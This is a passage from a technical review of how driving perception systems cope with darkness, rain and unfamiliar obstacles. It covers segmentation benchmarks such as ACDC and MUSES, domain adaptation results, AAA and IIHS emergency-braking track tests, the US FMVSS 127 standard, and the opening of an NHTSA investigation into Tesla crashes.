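The false positive rate for pixels doesn't determine the number of false alarms. On the obstacle track, SAFe wrongly flags 0.04% of normal road pixels when it catches 95% of the obstacle pixels. In a two-megapixel image that is 39% road, this amounts to about 300 pixels. They could form a harmless fringe around a real obstacle, or six false obstacles of 50 pixels each.

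Counts of false regions are more useful. At the half-overlap setting, maximized entropy produced 158 false regions in the 327 obstacle images, or about one for every two images. At ten frames a second, that rate would produce over 17,000 an hour. Real driving would give a different figure, because these images show unusual surfaces and every one contains an obstacle. Genilotti and colleagues criticize SegmentMeIfYouCan for having no images of normal roads without anomalies, which cars see nearly all the time.

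Chan and colleagues also discarded predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, a limit they based on the smallest real obstacles. Without that filter, the number of false regions rose from 158 to 758.

Suppose a better system, in an invented example, reports a false obstacle in 1% of frames. A car that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour:

36,000 × 0.01 = 360 false alarms per hour

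That is one every ten seconds, far too many for a car that brakes each time. Tracking software can reduce the number by waiting until an object appears in the same place in three frames in a row. If each false detection were independent of the last, the calculation would be:

36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 false alarms per hour

The car would then have one false alarm in about 28 hours. But a puddle or a tar patch can cause false detections in many consecutive frames. Suppose 10% of the false detections come from such features, and each feature stays in view for ten frames. Then 36 of the 360 false detections an hour come from 3.6 features, all of which pass the three-frame check. Tracking removes nearly all the flickering errors, so the persistent ones soon determine the false alarm rate.

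Waiting for three detections in a row also adds a delay. If the model detects a real mattress in every frame, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first. If it misses a frame before then, the count starts again. The table shows the average delay from the first frame in which the mattress is in view, assuming that misses are independent and the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph).

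| Detection rate per frame | Average delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 seconds | 6 metres |
| 80% | 0.4 seconds | 11 metres |
| 50% | 1.3 seconds | 39 metres |

At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, so the 39 metres it travels during the delay can determine whether it hits the mattress. If darkness or rain lowers the detection rate per frame, the same tracking rule takes longer, and the car already has less warning in those conditions.

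A looser rule, such as three detections in any five frames, reduces the delay but lets through about six times as many random false alarms. The planner can also respond in stages, easing off the accelerator after one detection and braking hard only after several. Uber's system in Tempe handled the same problem much more crudely, by delaying emergency braking for one second.

Computing time is another problem. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on a workstation graphics processor, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 231 metres in that time. Tiny-Dinomaly can process ten frames a second, but its published scores come only from simulated roads.

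## Training on night and rain images: how much of the gap closes

Training a model on night or rain images greatly improves its recognition of ordinary things such as roads, cars and pedestrians. In one well-documented comparison, it closes about nine-tenths of the gap to daytime performance in rain and about three-quarters at night. However, some of that improvement has little to do with darkness or rain, and part of the remaining gap at night is in areas of the image that people can't make out either.

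### Two datasets of bad conditions

The comparison uses the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (*ACDC*), which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool introduced in 2021. They drove around Switzerland with a camera and selected 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, using only stretches where the condition was intense. They also drove each route in clear daylight and used GPS to pair every image with a view of the same place. The dataset has no images of rain at night.

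ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, whose images were taken on clear days, so researchers can train a model on one dataset and test it on the other. Earlier datasets had few night images with usable pixel labels. In BDD100K, about 40% of the images with boxes around objects show night scenes, but only 3% of the images with pixel labels do, and the pixel labels contain serious errors.

Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) used a lidar, a radar and an event camera alongside an ordinary camera to record *MUSES*, a set of 2,500 labelled images that also comes from Switzerland. Each pixel of an event camera records changes in brightness as they happen, which helps the camera handle very bright and very dark areas at once. Night scenes make up 1,000 of the images, including 250 in rain.

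Both datasets probably make rain look easier than it can be. In rain, Sakaridis and colleagues kept their camera behind the windscreen, and Brödermann and colleagues regularly wiped the window in front of theirs.

### Labelling a dark image

Annotators may not be able to tell what a dark image shows, so the ACDC and MUSES teams labelled images in two stages. In the first, annotators saw only the image and left unclear areas blank. In the second, they used the daytime view and neighbouring video frames to fill gaps and correct mistakes. MUSES annotators could also check lidar and event-camera data. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image for ACDC and 4.6 hours for MUSES.

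The daytime view shows fixed objects such as kerbs and walls, but not the people and vehicles that were there that night, so annotators relied on the other frames and sensors to label those. In ACDC, anything still unclear is left unlabelled and excluded from both training and scoring, so the labels may omit a pedestrian whom nobody could make out.

Brödermann and colleagues measured how much the labels matter. They scored one camera-only model against both sets of labels, using panoptic quality, which rewards a model for finding and outlining each object or region:

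panoptic quality = total overlap of the matches / (matches + ½ × false finds + ½ × misses)

A match requires an overlap (intersection over union) above 50%. If a model finds seven of ten pedestrians with an average overlap of 80% and reports one who isn't there, its score is 5.6/9, or 62%.

The model scored 58.0% against the first-stage labels and 46.9% against the final labels, which included about 50% more objects. A benchmark labeled only from the dark image can therefore greatly overstate a model's performance.

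### Scores before and after training

Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a widely used pixel-labelling network, on different sets of images and tested each version on night and rain images. The ACDC dataset supplied 400 training images for each condition. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Training images | Tested at night | Tested in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime (Cityscapes) | 25.0% | 50.0% |
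| Fog | 40.7% | 63.5% |
| Snow | 38.0% | 69.3% |
| Rain | 46.0% | 73.5% |
| Night | 59.2% | 55.6% |
| All four conditions | 60.9% | 74.1% |

Training on night images raised the night score by 34 points. Training on daytime rain images alone raised it by 21, so most of the gain did not require night images. Those 21 points probably came from learning ACDC's camera and Swiss streets, and from training on poor-quality images in general. The rain score rose by 23.5 points with training on rain images and by 19.3 with training on snow images.

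Using all four conditions gave the network four times as many images, yet added only 1.7 points at night and 0.6 in rain.

For the remaining distance to daytime performance, the clearest figures are for another network, HRNet:

| HRNet | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear daytime images | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Trained on all of ACDC | 65.3% | 77.7% |
| Daytime score on Cityscapes | 80.4% | 80.4% |
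| Remaining distance | 15.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Share of the gap closed | 75% | 92% |

Training on images of bad conditions did not have to make the network worse in daylight. A version trained on both datasets scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC as a whole.

The remaining gaps are approximate because the daytime score comes from other streets and another camera. For example, the network in *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) scored higher in ACDC's rain (78.6%) than on clear Cityscapes images (76.8%), probably because the two sets differ in difficulty for reasons besides weather. At night it scored 64.6%, slightly less than HRNet had five years earlier. That doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because Leta and colleagues designed a smaller network that could run at 93 images a second on hardware suitable for a car. *LiDSeg* also lists a much larger network, ViT-Adapter,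 with 78.4% on ACDC as a whole, but gives no separate night score for it.

The difference between night and rain also varies widely across the 19 classes. DeepLabv3+ trained and tested at night averaged 14.3 points lower than the version trained and tested in rain. Pedestrians scored only 3.4 points lower, while trucks scored 8.3% at night and 67.7% in rain, which accounts for more than a fifth of the difference in the average. Signs, walls, vegetation and sky, which are often unlit, scored 14 to 22 points lower. Because mIoU counts pixels, the pedestrian score mostly reflects people close to the camera and can't be converted into a miss rate.

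### Results on a different car's images

Brödermann and colleagues trained a stronger network, Mask2Former, on each of three datasets and evaluated every version on all three, which tests whether the gain carries over to other streets and cameras.

| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on ACDC | Tested on MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 83.7% | 65.7% | 58.9% |
| ACDC | 70.9% | 76.3% | 66.9% |
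| MUSES | 73.1% | 72.0% | 77.1% |

Without any training on bad conditions, Mask2Former scored 65.7% on ACDC and HRNet scored 35.3%. Training on ACDC's own images added 10.6 points to Mask2Former's score, so using a better network, pretrained on a large collection of general photographs, made more difference than training on those images.

Training on MUSES instead of Cityscapes raised the ACDC score by 6.3 points, about 60% of the gain from training on ACDC's own images. Training on ACDC gave only 44% of the gain on MUSES that training on MUSES itself gave. The rest of the gain seems to depend on training images that match the test set's camera, places or labelling style.

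On clear daytime images, the version trained on ACDC also scored 12.8 points lower than the version trained on Cityscapes. Visibility is good in those images, so the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test images. The same kind of mismatch must also cause some of the loss when a model trained on clear daytime images is tested in bad conditions.

### Learning from unlabelled images

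ACDC's 1,600 training images took about 5,300 hours to label, at 3.3 hours each. Domain adaptation is meant to avoid this work by training the network on labelled daytime images together with unlabelled night and rain images.

In 2021 this worked only moderately well. The best method Sakaridis and colleagues tested, FDA, adjusts labelled daytime images to match the overall colours and brightness of images from the new condition.

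| Same basic network | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.1% | 44.5% |
| FDA, using unlabelled images | 37.1% | 53.3% |
| Trained on labelled images | 45.4% | 57.6% |

The adaptation method FDA improved the score about half as much as training on labelled images did at night, and about two-thirds as much in rain. Some other methods did worse than no adaptation. Across all four conditions, FDA scored 45.7%. The same basic network scored 47.1% after training on 100 labelled images, 49.3% after 200 and 55.3% after 1,600, so each doubling of the labelled data added about 2 points.

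Later methods improved quickly. The table shows their mIoU across all of ACDC, with no ACDC labels used in training.

| Method | Year | ACDC score |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 2020 | 45.7% |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4% |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4% |
| CoDA | 2024 | 72.6% |
| WA²Net | 2025 | 73.8% |
| HeuSCM | 2026 | 72.9% |
| ICM | 2026 | 75.7% |

*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) presents HeuSCM, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present ICM in *ICM*. ICM scores slightly above the 75.0% that HRNet reaches with full labels and less than 3 points below ViT-Adapter.

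ICM uses two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the new images, and the student learns from those labels. The teacher then takes on a small part of what the student has learned, and the process repeats. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, for instance when the teacher labels a wet pavement as road.

To reduce this problem, ICM divides each image into 64 patches. It copies road pixels from patches where the teacher has high confidence over road in patches where the teacher has lower confidence. The student is then trained to make the same prediction for the original and the altered image. ICM does this only for background classes such as road, pavement and sky. In a smaller test with DAFormer, it raised the score from 62.6% to 64.5%, while copying pixels between different classes lowered it to 60.5%.

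Much of ICM's lead comes from DINOv3, a large pretrained model that SAFe also uses to find unfamiliar objects. When Li and colleagues put DINOv3 into the older MIC method, it scored about 74%, compared with the 70.4% published for the original. ICM added another 1.3 to 2.0 points. The exact contribution of DINOv3 is uncertain because the team could not reproduce MIC's published score with MIC's original network.

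These advances may have helped least at night. Li and colleagues say their improvement came mainly from fog and snow, and they suspect that ICM is weaker in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation look alike. Their method scored 77.4% on sky, compared with 95.6% for WA²Net. If the teacher model can't classify a dark area correctly, the labels it produces for training are unreliable there.

### Artificial weather and darkness

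Developers can also alter daytime images whose labels they already have. Researchers made Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes by adding a layer of fog or rain to clear images, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains. The original labels still apply, and each altered image has a clear version of exactly the same scene.

In early tests, training on artificial fog did not improve scores. In ACDC's real fog, a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6%, while RefineNet, trained on ordinary Cityscapes, scored 46.4%. Leta and colleagues found a better use for the artificial images. They first trained LiDSeg both to label a foggy image and to reconstruct the clear original, then trained it on labeled real images from ACDC. A small version scored 73.6% on ACDC's validation images with the reconstruction task and 67.0% without it. The task requires matched pairs of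 clear and foggy images, which are nearly impossible to record in moving traffic.

Artificial fog still can't replace real fog in training. The same small version scored 74.2% in dense artificial fog, but when trained only on artificial fog, it scored 53.5% on real fog images from Zurich. The streets also differed, so the difference in fog may not explain the whole drop.

Night is harder to imitate. Fog, rain and snow change an image's colour channels in similar ways, with a correlation above 0.8, but at night the correlation is about 0.5. Leta and colleagues point out that darkness adds sensor noise and uneven artificial lighting, and leaves little fine detail to reconstruct. Dimming a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce these effects.

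Newer methods use generative models to translate images from one condition to another. W-ControlUDA, for example, scored 72.8% on ACDC, about the same as other recent domain adaptation methods. That figure covers all four conditions, so it can't show whether generated images helped at night.

### The same images with more sensors

MUSES helps separate the benefit of adding a sensor from the benefit of adding data. Brödermann and colleagues trained several versions of one network on the same scenes, changing only which sensors supplied the input, and scored each version by panoptic quality.

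| Sensors | Day | Night | Day–night gap | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 49.4% | 39.4% | 10.0 points | 45.4% |
| Camera and event camera | 51.7% | 42.2% | 9.5 points | 48.2% |
| Camera and radar | 52.9% | 44.8% | 8.1 points | 49.9% |
| Camera and lidar | 53.7% | 48.0% | 5.7 points | 52.2% |
| All four | 54.1% | 49.7% | 4.4 points | 53.8% |

With all four sensors, the network did as well at night as the camera-only version did by day. Extra scenes can't explain this, but a larger network might explain part of it, because each sensor adds its own processing branch. Comparing the night and daytime gains helps allow for network size. The full set of sensors added 4.7 points by day and 10.3 at night, so about 5.6 points reflect the sensors' particular value in the dark. Lidar alone provides 4.3 of those 5.6 points.

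The benefit specific to rain is less clear. The sensors added 8.4 points in rain and 6.5 in clear weather, but some of that difference may come from darkness because a larger share of the rain images were taken at night.

The labels may also favour lidar and the event camera, because annotators used both to find objects that the ordinary camera had barely recorded. The test is still reasonable, because a car needs to avoid those objects whether or not its camera detects them.

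Adding lidar raised night panoptic quality by 8.6 points in MUSES, while adding 1,200 images of other bad conditions raised night mIoU by 1.7 points in ACDC. These metrics aren't directly comparable, but once a model has learned from a few hundred night images, another sensor may help more than further images from the same camera.

### Detecting objects in three dimensions

A self-driving system also has to estimate how far away an object is and how much space it occupies. Researchers often test this on nuScenes, which contains 20-second scenes recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Annotators marked the objects with 3D boxes at half-second intervals in each scene. Some scenes show night or rain, but the standard scores average over all conditions, so a system can score well overall and still perform poorly in the dark.

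A comparison like the one for ACDC would require training two copies of a 3D detector on the same total number of scenes, one with night and rain scenes and one without. Both would then be tested on night and rain separately. nuScenes may be too small to give a precise answer, as it was for Patel and Jung's error limits.

Robustness studies on nuScenes mostly test detectors on degraded sensor data. *SARFusion* (2026) compares detectors in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, but not in darkness. Its own detector has separate camera, lidar and combined branches, so it can rely on whichever suits the scene. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulates partial blockage of the camera and lidar data, and notes that developers typically train and test detectors on clean data. Neither experiment isolates the benefit of training on night or rain scenes.

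Bad weather also makes 3D labels less reliable. In MUSES's fog images, 22.3% of the labelled objects had no lidar points on them and another 21.1% had fewer than ten. Labels made from lidar alone would omit many of these objects, and if a detector missed them too, its score would not drop. Brödermann and colleagues therefore labelled the camera images instead.

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020) tested whether sensors can make up for missing training data. According to Tang and colleagues, it showed that a system that adapts how it combines its sensors can cope with harsh weather it has never trained on. The system's sensors included a gated camera, which sends out a pulse of infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. The pulse lights up a dark scene, and the shutter's timing removes much of the glare from nearer droplets. MUSES has no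 gated camera, so its results can't show how much one would add to lidar and radar.

### What training cannot recover

An object can be too faint to recognize in any single pixel and still be detectable. Suppose an unlit pedestrian changes each pixel's reading by s, and the random noise in a pixel is typically σ. Averaging n independent readings reduces the noise by √n, which gives:

signal-to-noise ratio = √n × s/σ

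If s is half of σ, one pixel has a ratio of 0.5, which is too low to be useful. A pedestrian who covers 400 pixels has a ratio of 10, which is enough for a network that has learned what shape to look for. Farther away, where the pedestrian covers only 16 pixels, the ratio is 2, and a detector sensitive enough to report it would also raise many false alarms. Combining nine video frames would increase the ratio to 6, but only if the software could track the pedestrian from frame to frame.

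Training can teach a network to combine pixels and frames in this way, but it can't help if the camera recorded the pedestrian and the road as exactly the same black. ACDC's images have 256 brightness levels per colour, so any difference smaller than one level is lost when the camera saves the image.

In that case, more training can teach the network how often black patches hide pedestrians, but the network still can't determine from a patch alone whether someone is there. Context can help. A person who was visible under a street lamp a second ago is probably still nearby, and a car can slow down for a crossing even when it detects no one there.

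Results from Sakaridis and colleagues give a rough measure of how much unreadable areas contribute to the gap between night and rain scores. They used a modified score that rewards a model for marking an unreadable area as uncertain instead of guessing. When they told DeepLabv3+ exactly which areas annotators could label correctly only with extra help, its night score rose from 59.2% to 67.1% and its rain score from 73.5% to 75.0%. The gap shrank from 14.3 points to 7.9, so nearly half of it came from areas that people couldn't read from the image alone.

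The network could not identify these areas itself. When its own confidence replaced the annotators' information, the score was 59.1% at night and 70.6% in rain, no better than if it had been certain about everything. A car therefore can't rely on such confidence scores to decide when to slow down.

### Rare objects in bad conditions

Researchers have seldom tested unfamiliar objects and bad conditions together. ACDC excludes objects outside its 19 classes from training and scoring, so missing a mattress on a dark road would not affect a model's score. SegmentMeIfYouCan does score obstacle detection, but its published obstacle scores don't cover night or snowstorms.

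The two problems also belong to largely separate research fields. For example, Li and colleagues deliberately leave domain adaptation out of their review of out-of-distribution detection.

ComsAmy, the benchmark that combines unusual objects with varied weather, is an exception. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) reports a related test, in which models learn seven classes from Cityscapes and must then recognize all 19 in ACDC. The test uses vision-language models to recognize classes from their names. Average scores ranged from 36.6% to 44.6%. Pedestrians scored 43.8% to 54.6%, but traffic signs scored 5.7% to 32.8% and riders no more than 14.5%.

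Traffic signs and riders are common, and the vision-language models have probably seen many pictures of them, so this test doesn't show how well a car would detect debris at night. Multiplying separate results for unfamiliar objects and for darkness wouldn't show this either. A system that detects 90% of unfamiliar objects by day and 80% of familiar ones at night won't necessarily detect 72% of unfamiliar ones at night, because anomaly segmentation depends on an object looking different from the road, and darkness reduces that difference and makes the road itself look unfamiliar.

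## Track tests of braking and driver assistance in the dark and wet

In a track test, testers drive a car towards a soft dummy at a set speed and record whether the car warns the driver, brakes and avoids contact. The result depends on the whole car, including its headlights, braking rules and brakes, while benchmark scores measure only what a model finds in recorded images.

Most of these tests concern automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. These systems typically use one or two cameras behind the windscreen and a radar behind the grille. Robotaxis usually have many more sensors, including lidar, so a failure in these tests doesn't show that a robotaxi would fail too.

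### Night braking in 2019

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, ran an early public test of pedestrian braking in the dark. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) covers four 2019-model-year cars: a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing its path. The track had no street lighting, and the cars used their low beams. AAA made four runs with each car, and all 16 ended in a collision at about full speed. No car gave a warning or braked.

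The cars did not do well by day either. At 20 mph they avoided the crossing adult dummy in 40% of runs, and a child dummy that ran out from between two parked cars in only 11%. AAA did not run the daytime test at 25 mph, so the results don't show exactly how much difference darkness made. But at 20 mph by day, every car warned of the crossing adult dummy in every run, so the cars could recognize it in good light.

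Crash records from the same period fit these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared vehicles with and without pedestrian braking. The equipped vehicles had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights, according to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions.

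IIHS then began rating vehicles on a night test. In the first round, described in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top grade, "superior", 7 earned "advanced", 8 earned "basic", and 4 received no credit. In daylight, 19 of the 23 had earned one of the top two grades.

### The same models in 2025

AAA repeated its night test six years later with newer versions of the same four models (*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025). An adult dummy again crossed an unlit, dry road in front of cars driving at 25 mph on low beams. This time each car made five runs, and AAA also tested by day at the same speed. The warning distances below are averages over the runs in which a car gave a warning.

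| Car | Avoided dummy, 2019 night | Avoided dummy, 2025 day | Avoided dummy, 2025 night | Warning distance, 2025 day | Warning distance, 2025 night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 18.0 m | 9.5 m |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 22.0 m | 22.3 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 18.5 m | 10.8 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m |
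| Total | 0 of 16 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | | |

Darkness made no measurable difference to when the Camry and the Tesla warned the driver. At this speed, their sensors evidently detected a dummy in ordinary clothing well enough. The Accord and the Malibu sometimes gave no warning in the dark, and when they did, it came at little more than half their daytime distance.

In five of the eight night collisions, the car braked too late or too weakly and hit the dummy at between 7 and 22 mph. In the other three, it did not react. A benchmark that only records whether an object was detected would not show this difference.

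Two of the Malibu's runs suggest that its braking can also vary after it detects the dummy. In both, the car began braking just under 9 metres from the dummy. In one it braked at up to 1.03 g and stopped before reaching the dummy, while in the other it reached only 0.69 g and hit the dummy at 22 mph. The software may have lost track of the dummy or become less certain about it after braking began, but the test data can't confirm either explanation.

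The Tesla's daytime collisions are a clearer case of a wrong response. In all five runs, the car warned of the dummy from at least 23 metres away, but its automatic emergency braking never came on. The car slowed only because the test driver released the accelerator after the warning, which let the electric motor slow it at about 0.2 g. At that rate, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 25 mph. In three runs the car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres, presumably because the dummy had just enough time to walk clear. In the other two, the car hit it at 16 mph.

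Releasing the accelerator also helped the Tesla at night. Its automatic braking began only 2 to 4 metres from the dummy, when AAA measured its speed at about 19 mph. A driver who ignored the warning and kept a foot on the accelerator might have had a worse result.

Five runs per car are too few to estimate a miss rate reliably, and all of them were at 25 mph. At 45 mph, even a car braking at a constant 1 g needs about 21 metres to stop, compared with 6 metres at 25 mph. At that higher speed, the night warnings in the Accord and the Malibu would come much too late.

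### More light with the same software

IIHS tested how changing only the lighting or the pedestrian's clothing affects automatic braking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. They combined three levels of street lighting with four outfits, and had the dummy cross from either side of the road. They also tested the dummy in black with high beams on.

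The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and the Subaru Forester in 2% (one of 53). The table shows the average reduction in speed before impact on a road without street lighting. A reduction of 100% means the car avoided the dummy every time.

| Clothing and headlights | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
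| Black, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda slowed much more with high beams than with low beams, though their software and sensors were unchanged, so a weak signal had been limiting both cars. Better training might have helped them use the available light, but this test shows only that extra light helped. An earlier IIHS study, which Kidd and Spivey cite, also found that high beams brought night performance close to daytime performance.

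With its low beams on, the Subaru stopped for a dummy dressed in black, so the available light was enough for at least one production system. The Subaru's system uses two cameras and no radar, so radar doesn't explain its success. The difference could come from the car's headlights, cameras or software, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

Brighter street lighting did not always help. With the dummy in black, the Mazda slowed by 31% at 10 lux and by 84% at 20 lux, the level US authorities recommend for crosswalks. With the dummy in white, the car slowed by only about 34% regardless of the street lighting. White cloth reflects more light than black, so a shortage of light can't explain why the Mazda slowed so much less for the dummy in white at 20 lux.

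### Reflective clothing

The results with reflective strips are the strongest evidence of a recognition problem. Kidd and Spivey placed the strips on the dummy's limbs and main joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognize a walking person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with these strips, even under street lighting that had helped them detect it in plain black.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have interpreted the strips as separate pieces instead of a complete human shape. If so, training on more people in reflective clothing could help. They also suggest that the hardware may be inadequate. For example, bright strips could cause the same exposure problem as an oncoming headlight. Testing the same car with retrained software would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

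In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder for cars to recognize. Kidd and Spivey had not tested reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which roadworkers usually wear. AAA tested that combination later that year, using a shirt and trousers that met the highest US standard for high-visibility clothing.

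At night, the Accord warned of the dummy in ordinary clothing in three of five runs but did not react to the dummy in high-visibility clothing in any of five. With the high-visibility clothing, the Camry again avoided the dummy every time, the Tesla improved from four successful runs to five, and the Malibu improved from one to three. Across all four cars, successful runs rose from 12 to 13 out of 20.

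The Accord's result on its own could be chance. If clothing made no difference, the car's three reactions in ten runs would all fall among the five runs with ordinary clothing about one time in 12. But the Honda CR-V had also failed to react to reflective clothing in the IIHS test, which makes a real weakness more likely. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, five in each outfit, so its software could recognize high-visibility clothing in good light. The night failure therefore involves the combination of headlights and reflective material, which a model would not necessarily learn to handle from daytime pictures of roadworkers.

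### What explains the improvement since 2019?

Night braking clearly improved between AAA's two tests, and IIHS began its night ratings in the middle of that period. The ratings gave carmakers a reason to improve, but AAA's comparison can't show that they caused the change. Cameras, processors and software were improving anyway, and there was no comparable group of unrated cars.

The results also don't separate the effects of better hardware from those of better training. AAA says manufacturers had improved both, but it did not measure the headlights or test old software in a new car. The Tesla improved from none of four runs to four of five after Tesla had removed the radar, so better radar can't explain the change. However, Tesla had also updated the cameras and headlights, so the result can't be credited to its data engine alone.

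Some of the gain may be specific to the test. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing organizations' use of standardized dummies may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly. A system could improve more at recognizing a standard dummy in standard clothes than at recognizing real pedestrians. The reflective clothing results suggest how much a small change in appearance can matter.

Testing the same car with old and new software, each with old and new headlights, would show how much each change contributed and whether they work better together. Carmakers could do this easily, but none of these studies includes such a comparison.

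### Water on the windscreen

There is much less track evidence on rain. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) used a nozzle to spray one litre of water a minute across the windscreen, in front of the camera. If the windscreen is about one square metre, that equals 60 millimetres of rain an hour on a parked car. A moving car runs into more drops, so lighter rain could put the same amount of water on its windscreen.

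The cars drove towards a stationary dummy car at 25 and 35 mph, with their wipers on. AAA planned four runs for each car at each speed, but stopped early if the first two ended in a significant impact. The braking results cover a 2020 Buick Enclave, Hyundai Santa Fe and Toyota RAV4.

| Test | Dry | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions at 25 mph | 0% | 17% |
| Collisions at 35 mph | 0% | 33% |
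| Lane-keeping runs that crossed a lane marking, at 45 mph | 37% | 69% |

The dry figures come from *Rain impairs performance of driver-assistance technology* (Bellon, 2021). The rain percentages match two collisions in 12 runs at 25 mph and four in 12 at 35 mph, so they are rough estimates. The lane-keeping tests also included a Volkswagen Tiguan, which left its lane in all four rain runs. Lane keeping depends on cameras because radar can't detect painted lines on a flat road.

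A shortage of pictures of cars can't explain the collisions, because cars are among the most common objects in any driving dataset and the same systems had just stopped for this dummy in dry conditions. The water had degraded the camera image, though possibly not beyond recovery. Training on images taken through a wet windscreen, faster wipers or greater reliance on radar might have helped.

The Tiguan could have provided a useful comparison because its emergency braking relied on radar alone, but AAA discovered this after the tests and left the car's braking results out of the report. The researchers also had not sprayed the radar sensors, partly because they expected rain to have little effect on them.

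AAA also tested the cars with simulated insects and dirt on the windscreen. The cars had no collisions at either speed, and their lane keeping did not get worse. Blocking small parts of the view apparently did less harm than a constantly changing film of water.

The experiment probably understates the danger of real rain because it took place by day on dry asphalt. It left out wet-road reflections, spray from other vehicles, raindrops farther ahead and the longer distance a car needs to stop on a wet surface. It also didn't test rain at night, when headlights reflected in water on the glass can hide more of the road.

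### Staged rare hazards in China

Dummies crossing an empty track are predictable, and carmakers know the test in advance. In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a more varied test, in which 36 cars faced staged hazards with their driver assistance switched on. The six motorway scenarios included a construction site at night, a crashed vehicle in the dark and an imitation wild boar crossing the road. No car passed all six, and Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best with five each.

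Some carmakers rejected the results. Huawei's car alliance, HIMA, called it a "so-called test" and refused to comment. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, welcomed the results and said that Chinese law prevents Tesla from exporting recordings, so it had come first without any local training data. If he was right, much of Tesla's training on roads elsewhere carried over to China. But the test did not examine any company's training data, so it can't confirm his explanation.

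The scenarios resemble real rare hazards better than a test with a single crossing pedestrian does, but their results are harder to interpret. A crash at a construction site at night could result from darkness, unfamiliar barriers or a late lane change. Repeating the scene by day would help separate these causes. With only six scenarios, a single run that goes well or badly by chance changes a car's score by 17 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little without many repeat runs.

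### The US night-time requirement

In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that works for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must respond to a pedestrian at speeds of up to 45 mph. In track tests at a range of lower speeds, the car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy, and the night tests use both low and high beams. The rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

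The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It supported automatic braking in general but argued that carmakers could not meet the standard's requirements with available technology. In AAA's later results, the Camry avoided the dummy in every night run, but each of the other three cars hit it at least once at a speed well below the standard's upper limit.

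FMVSS 127 specifies only the result, so a manufacturer can meet it with better hardware, more training on night images or both. The standard also includes false-alarm tests, such as driving over a steel plate in the road, so a car can't pass by braking for everything. But NHTSA does not run the tests in rain, so a car can comply without showing that it can detect a pedestrian through a wet windscreen.

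## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024 NHTSA, which wrote the US night braking standard, opened a defect investigation into crashes in poor visibility while FSD, Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system, was on. Tesla can draw on recordings from millions of cars, so the case gives some indication of how much a very large supply of recorded driving helps in such conditions.

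### From four crashes to nine

The investigation began with four crashes, described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Tesla had reported them under the Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to tell the agency about certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

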